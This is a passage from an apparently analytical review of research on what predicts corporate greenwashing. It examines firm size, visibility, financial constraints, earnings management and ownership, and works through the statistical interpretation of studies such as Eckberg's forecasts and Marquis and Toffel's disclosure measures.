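A characteristic can pass all these checks and still be of little use. The usual summary of a regression's fit is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictors account for:

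R² = 1 − variance of the errors / variance of the scores

Yu and colleagues report the adjusted version, which makes a small deduction for each extra predictor.

| Predictors in the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Company characteristics | 17.5% |
| Country characteristics | 5.6% |
| Cross-listing | 4.2% |
| All of them | 20.5% |

The first three figures add up to more than the fourth because the predictors overlap. For example, companies in some countries are more likely to have independent boards.

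A company's owners, board, size, finances, country and listings together explain 20.5% of the variation in greenwashing scores. Estimating a company's score from them gives a typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing the average for every company, because the typical error is a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and √(1 − 0.205) = 0.89.

Individual characteristics predict less. In Yu and colleagues' study, ten percentage points more board independence, or roughly one more independent director on their average board, is associated with a greenwashing score 0.09 lower, about a tenth of a standard deviation. They report this as a 0.85% fall in greenwashing for each 1% rise in independence, but percentage changes are not meaningful for a score centred near zero.

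Some of the explained variation may not reflect greenwashing. The share of independent directors is the predictor most likely to overlap with the score, and its correlation of −0.38 corresponds to an R² of 14%, so it could by itself account for most of what company characteristics explain. Eckberg's regressions do not have this problem. They explained a similar amount, between 15% and 20%, but that includes variation explained by industry, country and year.

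### From a doubled risk to a forecast

Studies of rare events often report that a trait multiplies the odds of greenwashing. To turn that into a forecast, a reader also needs the *base rate*, the share of all companies that greenwash. By the incident-based measure of Keresztúri and colleagues, about 7% of companies were caught at least once in 13 years. Suppose that companies without some trait have a 7% chance of being caught, and that the trait doubles the odds:

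odds = 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075

doubled odds = 0.151

chance = 0.151 / 1.151 = 13%

Of every 100 companies with the trait, 87 would never be caught greenwashing. An investor who avoided all 100 would, as far as anyone could tell, be wrong about those 87.

The same trait raises the chance of greenwashing by more where greenwashing is common. In the energy sector, where more than 40% of companies were caught, a trait that doubles the odds would raise the chance from 40% to 57%. A sensible forecast therefore starts with the rate in the company's industry and then adjusts for the company's characteristics.

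Several traits together can change a forecast more than one alone. Three unrelated traits that each double the odds would multiply them by eight, raising a 7% chance to 38%. But company characteristics are usually related. Large companies, for example, have more analysts following them, so treating size and analyst coverage as separate warning signs would count much of the same information twice.

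### Forecasting accusations in Europe

Eckberg tested how well many predictors, used together, forecast greenwashing accusations against companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index between 2011 and 2023. The accusations were collected the same way as those in Kathan and colleagues' study. After Eckberg dropped companies with missing data, the sample had 6,654 company-years, of which 377 had an accusation.

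The forecasts used only the previous year's information on a company's size, finances, emissions, ESG and disclosure scores, past environmental misconduct, and any earlier accusation of greenwashing. Eckberg fitted nine types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, to 70% of the company-years from 2012 to 2022 and used the other 30% to tune and compare them. Because the split was random, the same company could be in both groups, which makes a model look better than it is. The fairer test used data from 2023, which played no part in fitting or tuning the models. It covered 386 companies, of which 43 had been accused.

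Each model estimates a probability and flags a company when that probability reaches a cut-off. Eckberg set the cut-off by assuming how many times worse it is to miss a greenwasher than to flag an innocent company. For each assumed ratio, the table shows the 2023 results of the model that did best on the earlier data, with counts calculated from the rates Eckberg reports. The recurrent neural network is designed for sequences, and the random forest averages many decision trees. The last row shows the results of a simple rule that flags every company accused the year before.

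| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Method | Accused companies flagged (of 43) | Others flagged (of 343) | Flagged companies that were accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | Recurrent neural network | 43 | 184 | 19% |
| 9 to 1 | Recurrent neural network | 30 | 37 | 45% |
| 1 to 1 | Random forest | 18 | 11 | 62% |
| None assumed | Accused last year | 24 | 19 | 56% |

The first setting caught every accused company, but only by flagging 59% of the sample. That could suit a regulator deciding whose reports to read closely, but not an investor deciding whose shares to sell. At 9 to 1, the neural network found six more accused companies than the simple rule but raised 18 more false alarms. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the random forest made 36 mistakes and the simple rule made 38, so looking up last year's accusations achieves most of what the models do at that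 setting.

With only 43 accused companies, the 70% detection rate in the second row could plausibly be from 56% to 84%. In the 2023 data, 11% of companies had been accused, a high base rate. If the model worked equally well in a group where the rate was 7%, only 33% of the companies it flagged would be accused.

Some of the persistence from year to year is artificial, too. When a company had been accused in two separate years, Eckberg sometimes filled in the years between, assuming the greenwashing had continued. This added 43 company-years to the original data. Nobody making a forecast in those years could have known about the later accusation. But the models did only slightly worse without the previous year's accusations, so they don't depend on this persistence.

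In the neural network tuned for the 99 to 1 setting, the most influential predictor was the disclosure score, followed by problems with energy management, earlier accusations, company size and analyst coverage. Analyst coverage ranked fifth even though it had no significant link with accusations in the regressions that controlled for size. A characteristic can improve a forecast just by being correlated with the cause, so a high ranking is not evidence that changing the characteristic would change the company's behaviour. The models also forecast which companies will be accused, which is not quite the same as which will greenwash, and several of the leading predictors make a company easier to notice. The models had no separate data on board independence, chief executives or pay plans, so evidence on those characteristics has to come from studies that try to explain greenwashing.

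## Firm size and public visibility

Company size was one of the most influential predictors in Eckberg's forecasts of greenwashing accusations. Large companies may greenwash more, or more people may check their claims. These explanations are hard to separate because size affects both how much a company claims and how likely others are to catch it exaggerating.

Large companies have more customers, investors and campaigners asking about their environmental record, and answering costs them little relative to their revenue. A $500,000 sustainability report would take 0.5% of revenue at a company with sales of $100 million, but only 0.0005% at one with sales of $100 billion. Bowen (2014) argues in *Symbolic gaps in environmental strategies* that large companies are also powerful enough to help write the voluntary codes and certification schemes that outsiders use to judge them, so they can get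 credit for good intentions rather than results. However, a misleading claim by a well-known company makes a better news story, and the company has a more valuable reputation to lose.

### What large companies say and what they achieve

Bowen tested this argument with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Bowen predicted that larger companies would take more voluntary environmental action of any kind, that size would be more strongly linked to stated intentions than to real improvements, and that this difference would be largest where outsiders monitor companies least.

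Bowen and a research assistant looked for every study that reported a correlation between company size and voluntary environmental action, and asked other researchers for unpublished work. They found 70 correlations in 45 studies, with a combined sample of more than 85,000. Most of the studies included size only as a control variable. This reduces the risk of publication bias, since journals had little reason to accept or reject a paper based on its result for size.

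The pair then sorted the correlations by whether each study had measured stated intent (policies and announcements), implementation (a changed process or practice, such as a recycling scheme) or impact (a measured improvement, such as lower emissions or less waste).

| What the studies measured | Correlations | Average sample | Average correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | 16 | 708 | 0.13 |
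| Implementation | 28 | 187 | 0.10 |
| Impact | 26 | 2,700 | −0.01 |

Larger companies announced more and started more initiatives, but they were no better at reducing the harm they did. The first prediction therefore held for intent and implementation but not for impact, and the second held for the gap between intent and impact. The relationship with firm size did not differ significantly between intent, such as policy statements, and implementation, such as recycling schemes.

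The correlations are small. Even the largest, 0.13, means size explains less than 2% of the variation in stated intent. Individual studies ranged from −0.22 to 0.46, a wider spread than chance would produce, so the relationship probably differs across settings. The rows of the table also come mostly from different studies of different companies. They show that larger companies tend to promise more and don't tend to have better results, but they don't show that the same large companies made promises and broke them.

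The third prediction had less support. Bowen used four signs of weak monitoring: a developing country, a subsidiary or single plant, a low-pollution industry, and data from before 2000. The gap between intent and impact was wider mainly among subsidiaries and plants, which attract less attention than the parent company. It was not reliably wider in low-pollution industries or in the older data. The 70 correlations were divided among so many groups that these tests could easily have missed a real difference, and the one clear positive result could be due to chance.

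### Damage, scrutiny and size

Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, distinguish generic visibility, which is being well known, from domain-specific visibility, which is being known for a particular issue, such as pollution. Walmart is famous in general, but its huge workforce makes it particularly visible on labour relations. Banks are usually large but cause little direct environmental damage, most metal mining companies are small but cause a lot, and oil refiners are both large and damaging.

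One study measured companies' general visibility by their sales and their environmental visibility by the cost of their environmental damage. Among 4,484 companies in 38 countries, environmental visibility discouraged selective disclosure more than general visibility did. General visibility discouraged it only where civil society could scrutinise companies closely.

The later version of the study, which covers 15,037 company-years, uses sales only as a control variable. A company whose damage was one standard deviation greater had a selective disclosure score about 0.10 lower, or 0.44 of a standard deviation, which is a large difference for this literature. The coefficient on sales was −0.005, with a standard error of 0.005, so size does not seem to matter once the regression includes damage.

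But size is part of the damage figure. Marquis and Toffel use total damage, which their data provider models from revenue:

log damage = log revenue + log (damage per dollar of revenue)

If one company is ten times as large as another and does the same damage per dollar of sales, it does ten times the total damage. Together, the coefficients on sales and total damage imply that its selective disclosure score should be about 0.12 lower, or half a standard deviation. The sales coefficient alone can't show that size is unimportant, because it compares companies with equal total damage, which means the larger one must be much cleaner per dollar. The simple correlation between sales and selective disclosure is −0.24, which also suggests that larger companies are less selective.

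The extra effect that Marquis and Toffel found in countries with more scrutiny was modest. In countries with an average number of environmental groups per person, companies with one standard deviation more damage scored 0.103 lower. In countries where the number of groups per person was one standard deviation higher, they scored 0.119 lower. Civil liberties and a country's connections to the rest of the world strengthened the relationship between damage and score by similar amounts. For companies with average damage, neither the number of groups per person nor civil liberties made a detectable difference to the score.

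These measures describe countries, so they show where activists could pressure a company but not whether they did. The formula may also explain some of the result. If heavy emitters such as cement makers publish their greenhouse gas figures because investors or regulators ask for them, they will look candid even if they hide everything else. The study's controls for industry and for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, only partly address this problem.

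Bowen's results are compatible with Marquis and Toffel's, because a large company can publish accurate figures for its worst pollutants and also announce policies that do nothing to reduce them. Such a company would do well on Marquis and Toffel's measure and still show the gap that Bowen describes.

### A size coefficient close to zero

Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a company's size, measured by the logarithm of its assets, and its peer-relative greenwashing score. In their main regression, the coefficient was 0.0009 with a standard error of 0.0084, which gives a plausible range of about −0.016 to 0.018. Even a tenfold difference in assets would therefore change the score by at most about 0.04, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. The coefficient stayed small in other versions of the regression, ranging from −0.015 to 0.020.

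This is good evidence that size makes little difference to this score among large companies, but much weaker evidence about small ones. The sample came from the MSCI All Country World Index, which covers about 85% of the value of the world's stock markets and leaves out small companies. About a quarter of the company-years also had no greenwashing score, in some cases because the company had disclosed nothing.

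A study that samples only large companies can miss an effect of size if the effect levels off. Suppose companies exaggerate more as they grow from 50 employees to 5,000, because they start publishing sustainability reports, and that further growth makes no difference because every company of that size already publishes one. A study of companies with more than 5,000 employees would find a coefficient of zero, which would be accurate for those companies but would miss the difference between them and small ones. If greenwashing instead rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase in assets, a sample of large companies would still give roughly the right slope, though with a larger standard error.

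Size can also raise both halves of the score, because larger companies tend to disclose more and get higher ESG ratings. If being ten times as large adds 0.4 standard deviations to both the disclosure and performance scores, the difference between them doesn't change. The performance score seems to be higher for companies with more policies and targets, which Bowen found is true of larger companies, so a coefficient of zero may mean only that size inflates both scores equally.

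### Who is watching

Press coverage depends on a company's reputation as well as on how much it pollutes. Marquis and Toffel cite a study of oil companies by Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee, which found that the press gave more coverage to spills by companies with very good or very bad ratings for social responsibility. A good reputation can therefore make a spill more newsworthy, which gives a company with a green image more to lose from one. Press reports will also overstate how often such companies have spills, compared with companies of middling reputation.

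Financial analysts follow large companies most closely, but they may make more difference at small ones. Kathan and colleagues found a smaller gap between apparent and real environmental performance at companies with more analysts, especially companies that were small, had high carbon emissions or were in polluting industries. A large company already has many observers, so one more analyst may add little. The finding is a correlation, and analysts may prefer to follow companies whose reports they trust.

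Small investors have less time and data than analysts, and few will compare a company's targets with its emissions. Their attention could therefore encourage a company to publish more but not to pollute less, which would produce greenwashing. So the number of people watching a company may matter less than what they can check.

Cross-listing exposes a firm to foreign regulators and investors, who may demand more than those at home. After all of Yu and colleagues' controls, a difference of 0.14 remained (standard error 0.026), which is a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The estimate depends on how the regression accounts for differences between countries, and it fell to 0.092 when the researchers replaced national income with a United Nations index of income, education and life expectancy.

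Foreign exchanges mostly regulate financial reporting and governance, so cross-listing, like appointing independent directors, could lower a company's greenwashing score without affecting its environmental claims. Marquis and Toffel's measure avoids this problem because it counts only environmental indicators. They also found less selective disclosure among companies listed abroad, with scores 0.027 lower, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. They say companies without a foreign listing disclosed selectively "nearly twice as much", but the ratio means little because both groups' average scores are below zero.

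The agreement between two very different measures makes the link with cross-listing more credible than most. But it doesn't show that listing abroad changes a company's behaviour, since companies that are already open may be more willing to accept foreign disclosure rules. A better test would follow the same companies before and after they listed abroad. The evidence on foreign sales is weaker. Their coefficient in Marquis and Toffel's study just missed significance at the 5% level, and foreign sales data were missing for almost two-thirds of company-years.

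### Size effects that come from the measure

A larger company can get a higher greenwashing score than a smaller one even if their environmental records are identical and their reports are equally honest. For example, the larger company might have a reporting department and publish enough to score 1 standard deviation above average for disclosure, while the smaller has one part-time employee for the job and scores 0.5 standard deviations below average. If both have average performance ratings, the larger company's greenwashing score is 1.5 higher before any sector adjustment.

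Other measures can create size effects too, and not always in the same direction.

| Measure | How size enters | Likely effect on large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure minus performance | They publish more, but may also get higher ratings | Could look better or worse |
| Selective disclosure | They report more indicators, which allows higher scores | Can look worse |
| Omission and vagueness | They cover more of the expected topics | Look better |
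| Gap divided by the logarithm of assets | The same positive gap is divided by a larger number | Look better |
| Documented incidents | They have more sites where something can go wrong | Look worse |
| Public accusations | More people check their claims | Look worse |

Size alone can make a company much more likely to have a recorded incident. If each plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, a company with one plant has a 1% chance of appearing in the data, while a company with 100 equally safe plants has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Counting accidents per plant or per unit of output would remove most of this difference, but this isn't possible when the data show only whether a company had an accident.

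For accusations, the problem is detection:

accusation rate = share of companies that greenwash × share of greenwashers that get caught

Kathan and colleagues found that greenwashing accusations cluster among large, highly rated companies. This is consistent with large companies greenwashing more, being caught more often when they do, or both. Suppose 10% of large companies and 10% of small ones greenwash, and campaigners catch half of the large offenders but only one in twenty of the small ones. Then 5% of large companies and 0.5% of small ones would be accused, so large companies would seem ten times as likely to greenwash even though the true rates are equal.

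### Using size to judge a company

The larger a company is, the higher the estimated probability should be that it will be accused of greenwashing. At least among large listed companies, size should hardly change the estimated probability that a company's claims are misleading. There is too little evidence on small and private companies to adjust that estimate in either direction, and a lack of accusations against them may only mean that nobody has checked their claims.

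Size is more useful for deciding what to check. Almost any large company can produce an environmental policy, a target and a list of initiatives, so these are weak evidence of its conduct. Measured emissions are better evidence, particularly if the published figures cover the company's main sources of damage. Comparing the parent company's promises with records from individual sites is also useful, because Bowen found the widest gap among subsidiaries and plants.

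A bank or clothing brand may get constant press attention that has little to do with its environmental record, so its fame is a poor reason to trust its green claims. A mining company that few consumers have heard of may face closer environmental scrutiny from campaigners and regulators.

Companies with a foreign listing disclose less selectively on average than those without one, but the difference is only an eighth of a standard deviation, so a listing is no substitute for an audit. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) suggest that reporting programmes could save money by tailoring their requirements to companies' institutional environments. In the working version of the study, they also suggest exempting companies from strict checks if they are listed on exchanges with strong transparency rules. The difference is too small to justify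 that exemption, because many companies with foreign listings will still disclose more selectively than the average company without one.

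## Financial constraints and profitability

Large companies can usually borrow more cheaply than small ones, so researchers often use size as a proxy for access to capital. A company is *financially constrained* when it cannot raise money for worthwhile projects, or must pay much more than other companies to do so. Financial constraint could widen the gap between a company's environmental claims and its conduct by making it pollute more, giving it more reason to look clean, or both. The evidence that constraint increases pollution is good, but the evidence that it increases exaggeration is weaker.

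### Why a shortage of cash favours talk

Pollution control, or abatement, costs money immediately, while most of its benefits, such as avoided fines, come later. Environmental claims cost little, and if they persuade investors, the company can quickly borrow or sell shares on better terms. Any damage from claims that turn out to be false also comes later. A financially constrained company pays more to raise money, so it gives less weight to future benefits and damage.

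Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a scrubber that will save it $13 million in fines in three years. It can also make a misleading claim that brings in $0.5 million now, after the cost of publicity, but carries an expected loss of $0.65 million from exposure in three years. The table shows the value of each choice in today's money.

| Choice | Company that pays 5% for money | Company that pays 15% |
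|---|---|---|
| Buy the scrubber | 13/1.05³ − 10 = $1.2 million | 13/1.15³ − 10 = −$1.5 million |
| Make the claim | 0.5 − 0.65/1.05³ = −$0.06 million | 0.5 − 0.65/1.15³ = $0.07 million |

A company with access to cheap financing gains by cleaning up and reporting honestly, while a financially constrained company facing the same fines and risk of exposure gains by greenwashing instead of cleaning up.

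There is strong evidence that financial constraints worsen companies' environmental performance. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Xu and Kim, 2022) used three events that changed American companies' access to money for reasons unlikely to be related to pollution. When constraints eased, toxic releases fell. Constraints made more difference where regulators and other outsiders monitored companies less closely, as one would expect if companies weigh the cost of abatement against the risk of legal liability. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility* (Goetz, 2018) used a change in US monetary policy that helped some companies more than others. The companies that benefited more reduced toxic emissions at their plants and were more likely to adopt abatement measures there. *Corporate Decarbonization under Financial Constraints* (Ng, Wang and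 Yu, 2023) found that financially constrained companies in 51 countries were less likely to decarbonise.

These studies are about conduct, but a company can widen the gap between its conduct and its claims without making a new claim if it cuts its abatement budget and leaves last year's promises on its website.

The second row depends on whether a green image lowers the cost of capital. Yu and colleagues cite a study of American companies that had just published their first social responsibility report. Those with better records than their peers could then raise equity more cheaply, which suggests that investors reward good performance and not just publicity. *Low-Carbon Transition Capacity* (2026) supports this with data on revenue from environmentally beneficial activities, which is much harder to fake than a green slogan. Among 13,168 companies worldwide between 2014 and 2024, those that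 earned a larger share of their revenue this way were less financially constrained, especially if they were also heavy emitters.

Lenders also seem to charge companies more if they greenwash. Smith School of Business' *The High Cost of Looking Green* describes research that found borrowing costs up to 9.1 basis points higher for each unit of greenwashing, or $91,000 a year on a loan of $100 million. *Behind the green mirage* (2025), which covers 1,276 listed European companies between 2002 and 2022, also links greenwashing to more expensive debt and higher credit risk. A company may still gain by exaggerating if it raises the money before lenders notice. These results make predictors harder to identify, because if greenwashing makes borrowing more expensive, greenwashers will look financially constrained even when constraint did not cause the greenwashing.

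### Measuring constraint

Nobody can observe directly which projects a company would have funded with better access to money, so researchers infer constraint from its accounts.

| Measure | What it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Investment–cash flow sensitivity | How closely investment follows cash flow | Strong cash flow may also mean better opportunities to invest |
| Size–age index | Assets and years since listing | A sudden cash crisis at a large, old company |
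| Kaplan–Zingales index | Cash flow, cash, dividends, debt and market value | High debt may mean that lenders trust the company |
| Whited–Wu index | Cash flow, dividends, long-term debt, size and sales growth | A company may grow slowly because demand is weak, and need no money |

The size–age index is popular because a company can't easily manipulate its age or size:

index = −0.737 × size + 0.043 × size² − 0.040 × age

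Size is the natural logarithm of assets in millions of inflation-adjusted dollars, and a higher index value means more constraint. A company with assets of $100 million that listed five years ago scores about −2.7. The original version caps assets at $4.5 billion and age at 37 years, so every company above both caps scores −4.6, whether it has plenty of cash or is close to bankruptcy. The index is therefore of little use for identifying which companies are short of money in a sample of large companies. In a sample that includes small companies, a link between the index and a greenwashing score may have nothing to do with finance, because size also affects how much a company discloses.

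Cash holdings are also an ambiguous measure of financial constraints. A company may hold a lot of cash because it is rich or because it doubts that anyone will lend to it. A finding is more credible if it holds with several measures, particularly if at least one of them does not depend on company size.

### Companies that omit their penalties

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Financial constraints and corporate greenwashing strategies in China*, used undisclosed environmental penalties instead of ESG ratings to identify greenwashing. They checked whether listed companies had disclosed the penalties that Chinese authorities imposed on them in 2017 and 2018, and counted a company as greenwashing if it had left one out. Companies had disclosed only 13.6% of the penalties. Companies with more debt were more likely to omit penalties, and the main motive appeared to be a future need for investment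 and financing.

Whether a company discloses its penalties is one of the better measures of selective disclosure, because both the penalty and its omission are on record. Lublóy and colleagues call the measure powerful but point out that it is of little use in countries with strict disclosure rules and a free press, where companies typically disclose every penalty. It also doesn't cover what else the company published, so it can count companies as greenwashers even if they make no green claims. Comparisons must include only penalised companies, because otherwise anything that leads to more penalties, such as a cut in abatement, will appear to lead to more concealment.

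Companies in these data omitted penalties so often that knowing a company's debt does little to help predict whether it will omit one. If a typical penalty has an 86% chance of going undisclosed, doubling the odds of omission raises that chance to only 93%. It was reasonable to assume that a Chinese company's report from this period left out its penalties, whatever its finances.

*Going green or greenwashing* adds evidence on timing by studying the gradual spread of China's air quality monitoring network between 2009 and 2020, which put some companies under pressure earlier than others. Greenwashing rose in the short run, when monitoring and enforcement were still limited, and highly constrained companies were especially prone to it. This fits the mechanism well, since monitoring gave all the companies a new reason to look clean, but some could not afford to pollute less. Companies could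 not control the network's spread, but they could influence their finances, so constrained companies may have differed in other ways that explain their response.

Dongyang Zhang studied large companies in 47 countries and territories and found that financially constrained companies had higher peer-relative greenwashing scores. The result held with several measures of constraint. Scores were lower where banks and other intermediaries eased the constraints. Zhang also suggests that heavy debt may increase greenwashing by adding to financial pressure. However, the score subtracts a performance rating that rises with policies and targets. A company short of money may have fewer staff to write policies, and so appear to greenwash more even if its claims are accurate.

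### Profit and debt

Yu and colleagues used the same type of score for large companies in the same number of countries and found that profit and debt hardly mattered. They measured profit as return on assets (profit divided by assets) and debt as a share of assets, both relative to the company's industry. The last column of the table is approximate because it uses standard deviations from before the industry adjustment.

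| Predictor and regression | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in greenwashing score for a one standard deviation rise |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets, main regression | −0.15 (0.13) | −0.012 |
| Return on assets, without country factors or cross-listing | −0.33 (0.13) | −0.025 |
| Debt, main regression | −0.01 (0.06) | −0.003 |
| Debt, with five-year profits and the UN development index | −0.18 (0.08) | −0.033 |

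Even the largest of these differences is only about 4% of the score's standard deviation. More profitable companies had slightly lower scores in every version of the regression, but the link was significant at the 5% level only in versions that left out some or all of the country factors. The link may just reflect different disclosure habits in countries with more profitable companies. Average profits over three or five years predicted the score no better than a single year's profits.

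Where debt was significant, more indebted companies had lower greenwashing scores, the opposite of what Xia and Zhang found. This may be because lenders monitor the companies they lend to, or it may be a chance result in one of many specifications. Either way, a debt ratio alone is a poor warning sign of greenwashing at a large international company.

These weak results are compatible with the constraint mechanism, because profitability doesn't measure financial constraint. A profitable company that is growing fast can need far more money than it earns, while a company that made a loss last year may have plenty of cash. Neither ratio measures whether a company is about to ask investors for money, which was the main motive for greenwashing in Xia and colleagues' data.

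In a study of 349 Chinese companies between 2017 and 2020, summarised by the asset manager Mirova, companies with higher greenwashing scores had lower returns on assets. The researchers concluded that greenwashing reduces profits because covering up false claims is expensive. However, the correlation does not show which came first, because it would also appear if low profits led companies to greenwash.

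### Could rich companies greenwash more?

Profitable companies can afford advertising campaigns, reporting departments and certificates that struggling companies cannot. If greenwashing depends on this spending, it should increase when companies have more cash. Volkswagen was making billions of euros a year while it sold its "clean diesels", so companies can greenwash without being short of money.

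But a company that can afford publicity can usually afford some abatement too, so the effect of profit on the gap between claims and performance is uncertain. Most large companies can pay for publicity even in a bad year. The luxury argument is therefore more plausible for small companies, where the cost of a sustainability report is a real obstacle. Among large companies, Yu and colleagues' coefficients on profit suggest, if anything, slightly less greenwashing at more profitable companies. The best test would follow the same companies through good and bad years and measure their claims and emissions separately.

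### Greenwashing and earnings management

Companies under financial pressure may also flatter their accounts. Earnings management means using the discretion that accounting rules allow to report the profit that managers want. Researchers usually look for it in accruals, the part of profit that has not arrived as cash:

accruals = (net income − operating cash flow) / last year's assets

They predict each company's normal accruals from its sales growth, equipment and sometimes its profitability. Whatever the prediction doesn't explain is called discretionary accruals.

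Qiu's (2026) master's thesis, *Two Essays on Corporate Greenwashing and Financial Reporting Quality*, applied this method to 21,904 company-years from listed American companies between 2003 and 2024. The greenwashing score was again disclosure minus performance, but only for environmental matters. A company that scored one standard deviation higher had discretionary accruals larger by 0.20% to 0.25% of assets, or 3% to 4% of the average, which was 6% of assets. Loss-making companies had discretionary accruals larger by about four times that amount.

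The link is statistically solid but too small to help much in judging a single company. Qiu used the absolute size of discretionary accruals, so the result covers companies that understated their profits as well as those that inflated them. The thesis describes its fixed effects inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the regressions compare each company with itself over time or with others in its industry.

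Qiu argues that greenwashing causes earnings management, using a method that predicts each company's current greenwashing from its past greenwashing. The method works only if past greenwashing is connected to current accruals solely through current greenwashing. A lasting trait, such as a culture of exaggeration, would violate this assumption by affecting both past greenwashing and current accruals. The Hansen test, a standard check on the assumption, gave a p-value of 0.023, low enough to cast doubt on it.

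In the thesis's other essay, greenwashers also kept more conservative accounts, meaning that they recognised losses sooner than gains. This makes it harder to see them as simply dishonest. However, auditors and securities regulators check financial statements much more closely than sustainability reports, so careful accounts are not good evidence that a company's green claims are equally careful.

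### When cash falls or a share issue approaches

If a company's cash has fallen because it bought cleaner equipment, its environmental conduct should improve. If sales have collapsed or a lender has withdrawn, the company is likely to cut spending on abatement and then emit more, while keeping its old targets. This risk is greater where enforcement is weak. The most useful check is whether the budget still funds the targets. Plant-level emissions are the next best evidence, but an increase may take a year or more to appear.

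Companies are likely to report more good news and less bad news before a share issue or a large loan, so an assessor should compare their reports with regulators' penalty records. In many countries investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the boldest claims may appear in advertisements and sustainability reports instead. An assessor should be especially suspicious of a claim that appears in the advertising but not in the prospectus.

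No study reliably estimates how much either event should change the estimated probability of greenwashing. A modest increase is reasonable, but evidence that the company has cut abatement spending or omitted a penalty should be given much more weight than any financial ratio.

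## State, family and institutional ownership

Owners can influence both how much a company spends on cutting pollution and how much it says about those efforts. In 2014, while Volkswagen was still selling its "clean diesels", the Porsche and Piëch families held just over half of its votes, the German state of Lower Saxony held 20% and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund held 17%. None of these owners stopped the company's deception about emissions. One case cannot show whether such owners usually help prevent greenwashing, but they differ in what they want and in how much they can find out about the company.

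| Owner | What it usually wants | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| State | Political goals, such as jobs or cleaner air, and credit for officials | A lot, if it inspects the company |
| Family | Profit, a good name and a company to pass on | A lot, because relatives often manage the company or sit on its board |
| Institutional investor | Returns for clients, sometimes with ESG goals | Mostly published reports and ratings |

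### State owners

A government that owns a company can set goals that private shareholders would not fund. It can also send inspectors, demand internal records and replace the chief executive. State companies may have less reason to exaggerate their environmental performance if they can borrow from state banks regardless of what investors think of them.

Officials can count reports more easily than they can measure pollution, and companies will publish reports if officials reward them for it. A government that fines a company it owns bears part of the fine itself, and a local regulator may hesitate to punish a company whose boss has powerful friends.

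Dialogue Earth's *Environmental reporting in China still likely to be greenwash* cites a consultancy's count of 1,722 Chinese companies that issued social responsibility reports in 2012. In 2006, the only company to issue one was State Grid, the state-owned electricity company.

Marquis and Qian (2014), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, studied how about 1,600 listed companies responded to government signals between 2006 and 2009. They predicted that a company's decision to publish a report would depend on how much it needed the government's goodwill, which varies with state or private ownership and with whether its executives sit on political councils. They also predicted that the report's substance would depend on how likely officials were to check it. The results generally supported both predictions.

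If Marquis and Qian are right, state ownership is a less useful predictor than inspection. A private company that needs a permit may publish an empty report to please officials, and so may a state company that nobody checks. Their study is about disclosure and its substance, and a polluting company can still publish a substantive report. *Environmental social and governance reporting in China* (2013) also found that ownership status influenced how often companies disclosed, but this finding too concerns only disclosure.

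Later Chinese studies measure the gap between disclosure and performance. Cai and colleagues list state ownership among the factors that reduce this gap, but the two studies they cite support a narrower claim. H. Zhao and colleagues studied a reform that sorted state companies into commercial and public-service groups with different goals. It reduced greenwashing among those that did not follow the Global Reporting Initiative, a voluntary reporting standard. A state owner can apparently reduce greenwashing by changing the goals it sets for its companies, but this finding does not show that state companies greenwash less than private ones.

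G. Liu and colleagues compared state and private companies in China after the country opened its stock market further to foreign investors. Companies greenwashed more to attract these investors, but state companies greenwashed less than private ones, likely because they respond less to foreign investors. If so, the result is not evidence that state companies face closer inspection. The same companies could exaggerate more when their audience is officials.

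Close ties to an owner or a government can also worsen greenwashing. Cai and colleagues' review links greater decoupling to executives who hold posts at both a company and its controlling shareholder. It also links greenwashing to high government subsidies, perhaps because poor performers disclose selectively to keep their standing with officials.

There is little evidence on state ownership from outside China. *Family-Controlled Firms and Environmental Sustainability* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,832 companies from 35 countries, excluding China, Russia and the United States. About 270 of them are government-controlled, but the tests focus on family control. A state-controlled oil company in Norway faces a free press and independent courts, so the Chinese results may not apply to it. Readers can reasonably be slightly less suspicious of a Chinese state company's claims aimed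 at foreign investors, but not of claims that officials reward. Elsewhere, state ownership should hardly change the estimate of how likely a firm is to greenwash.

### Families

A family that owns a company often has most of its wealth in it and wants to leave it to its children. The family also values nonfinancial things, such as its name, its standing in the community and its control of the business, which researchers call *socioemotional wealth*. A chemical leak in the town where the family lives threatens both its money and its socioemotional wealth.

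Luis Gomez-Mejia, who helped develop the theory, says in Ruvinsky's *Unsoiled Reputations* that blame becomes personal when people can see who is behind a company, and that anonymity makes it easier to hide. But a family can protect its name either by polluting less or by hiding its pollution. The theory therefore makes a clearer prediction about how much family firms pollute where neighbours can see or smell it than about how far their claims depart from their conduct.

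*Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) tested the prediction about performance on 194 American public companies that had to report their emissions between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies had better environmental performance than the others, particularly at the local level, which is consistent with families caring what their neighbours think. Because the reporting was mandatory, this finding is more convincing than one based on ESG ratings. But the study did not compare what the companies claimed, and a company with cleaner plants can still exaggerate its environmental performance.

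Kim, Fairclough and Dibrell (2017), in *Attention, Action, and Greenwash in Family-Influenced Firms?*, came closer to measuring the gap. They studied 97 companies in five polluting industries, using letters to shareholders to measure how much attention top managers paid to the environment and a ratings database called KLD to measure what the companies did. A simplified version of their test is:

action = a + b × attention + c × family + d × (attention × family)

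Here "family" is 1 for a family-influenced company and 0 for any other. One more unit of attention goes with a change in action of b at nonfamily companies and b + d at family companies. With invented values of −0.2 for b and 0.5 for d, for example, more attention goes with less action at nonfamily companies (−0.2) and more action at family companies (0.3). The signs match the findings, in which nonfamily companies did less about the environment the more their managers wrote about it.

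This is the most direct evidence that family influence narrows the gap, but it comes from only 97 companies, and companies may get credit in a ratings database for programmes that achieve little. The negative relationship at nonfamily companies could also arise without greenwashing, if companies that have just had a spill write about it at length because their shareholders deserve to know.

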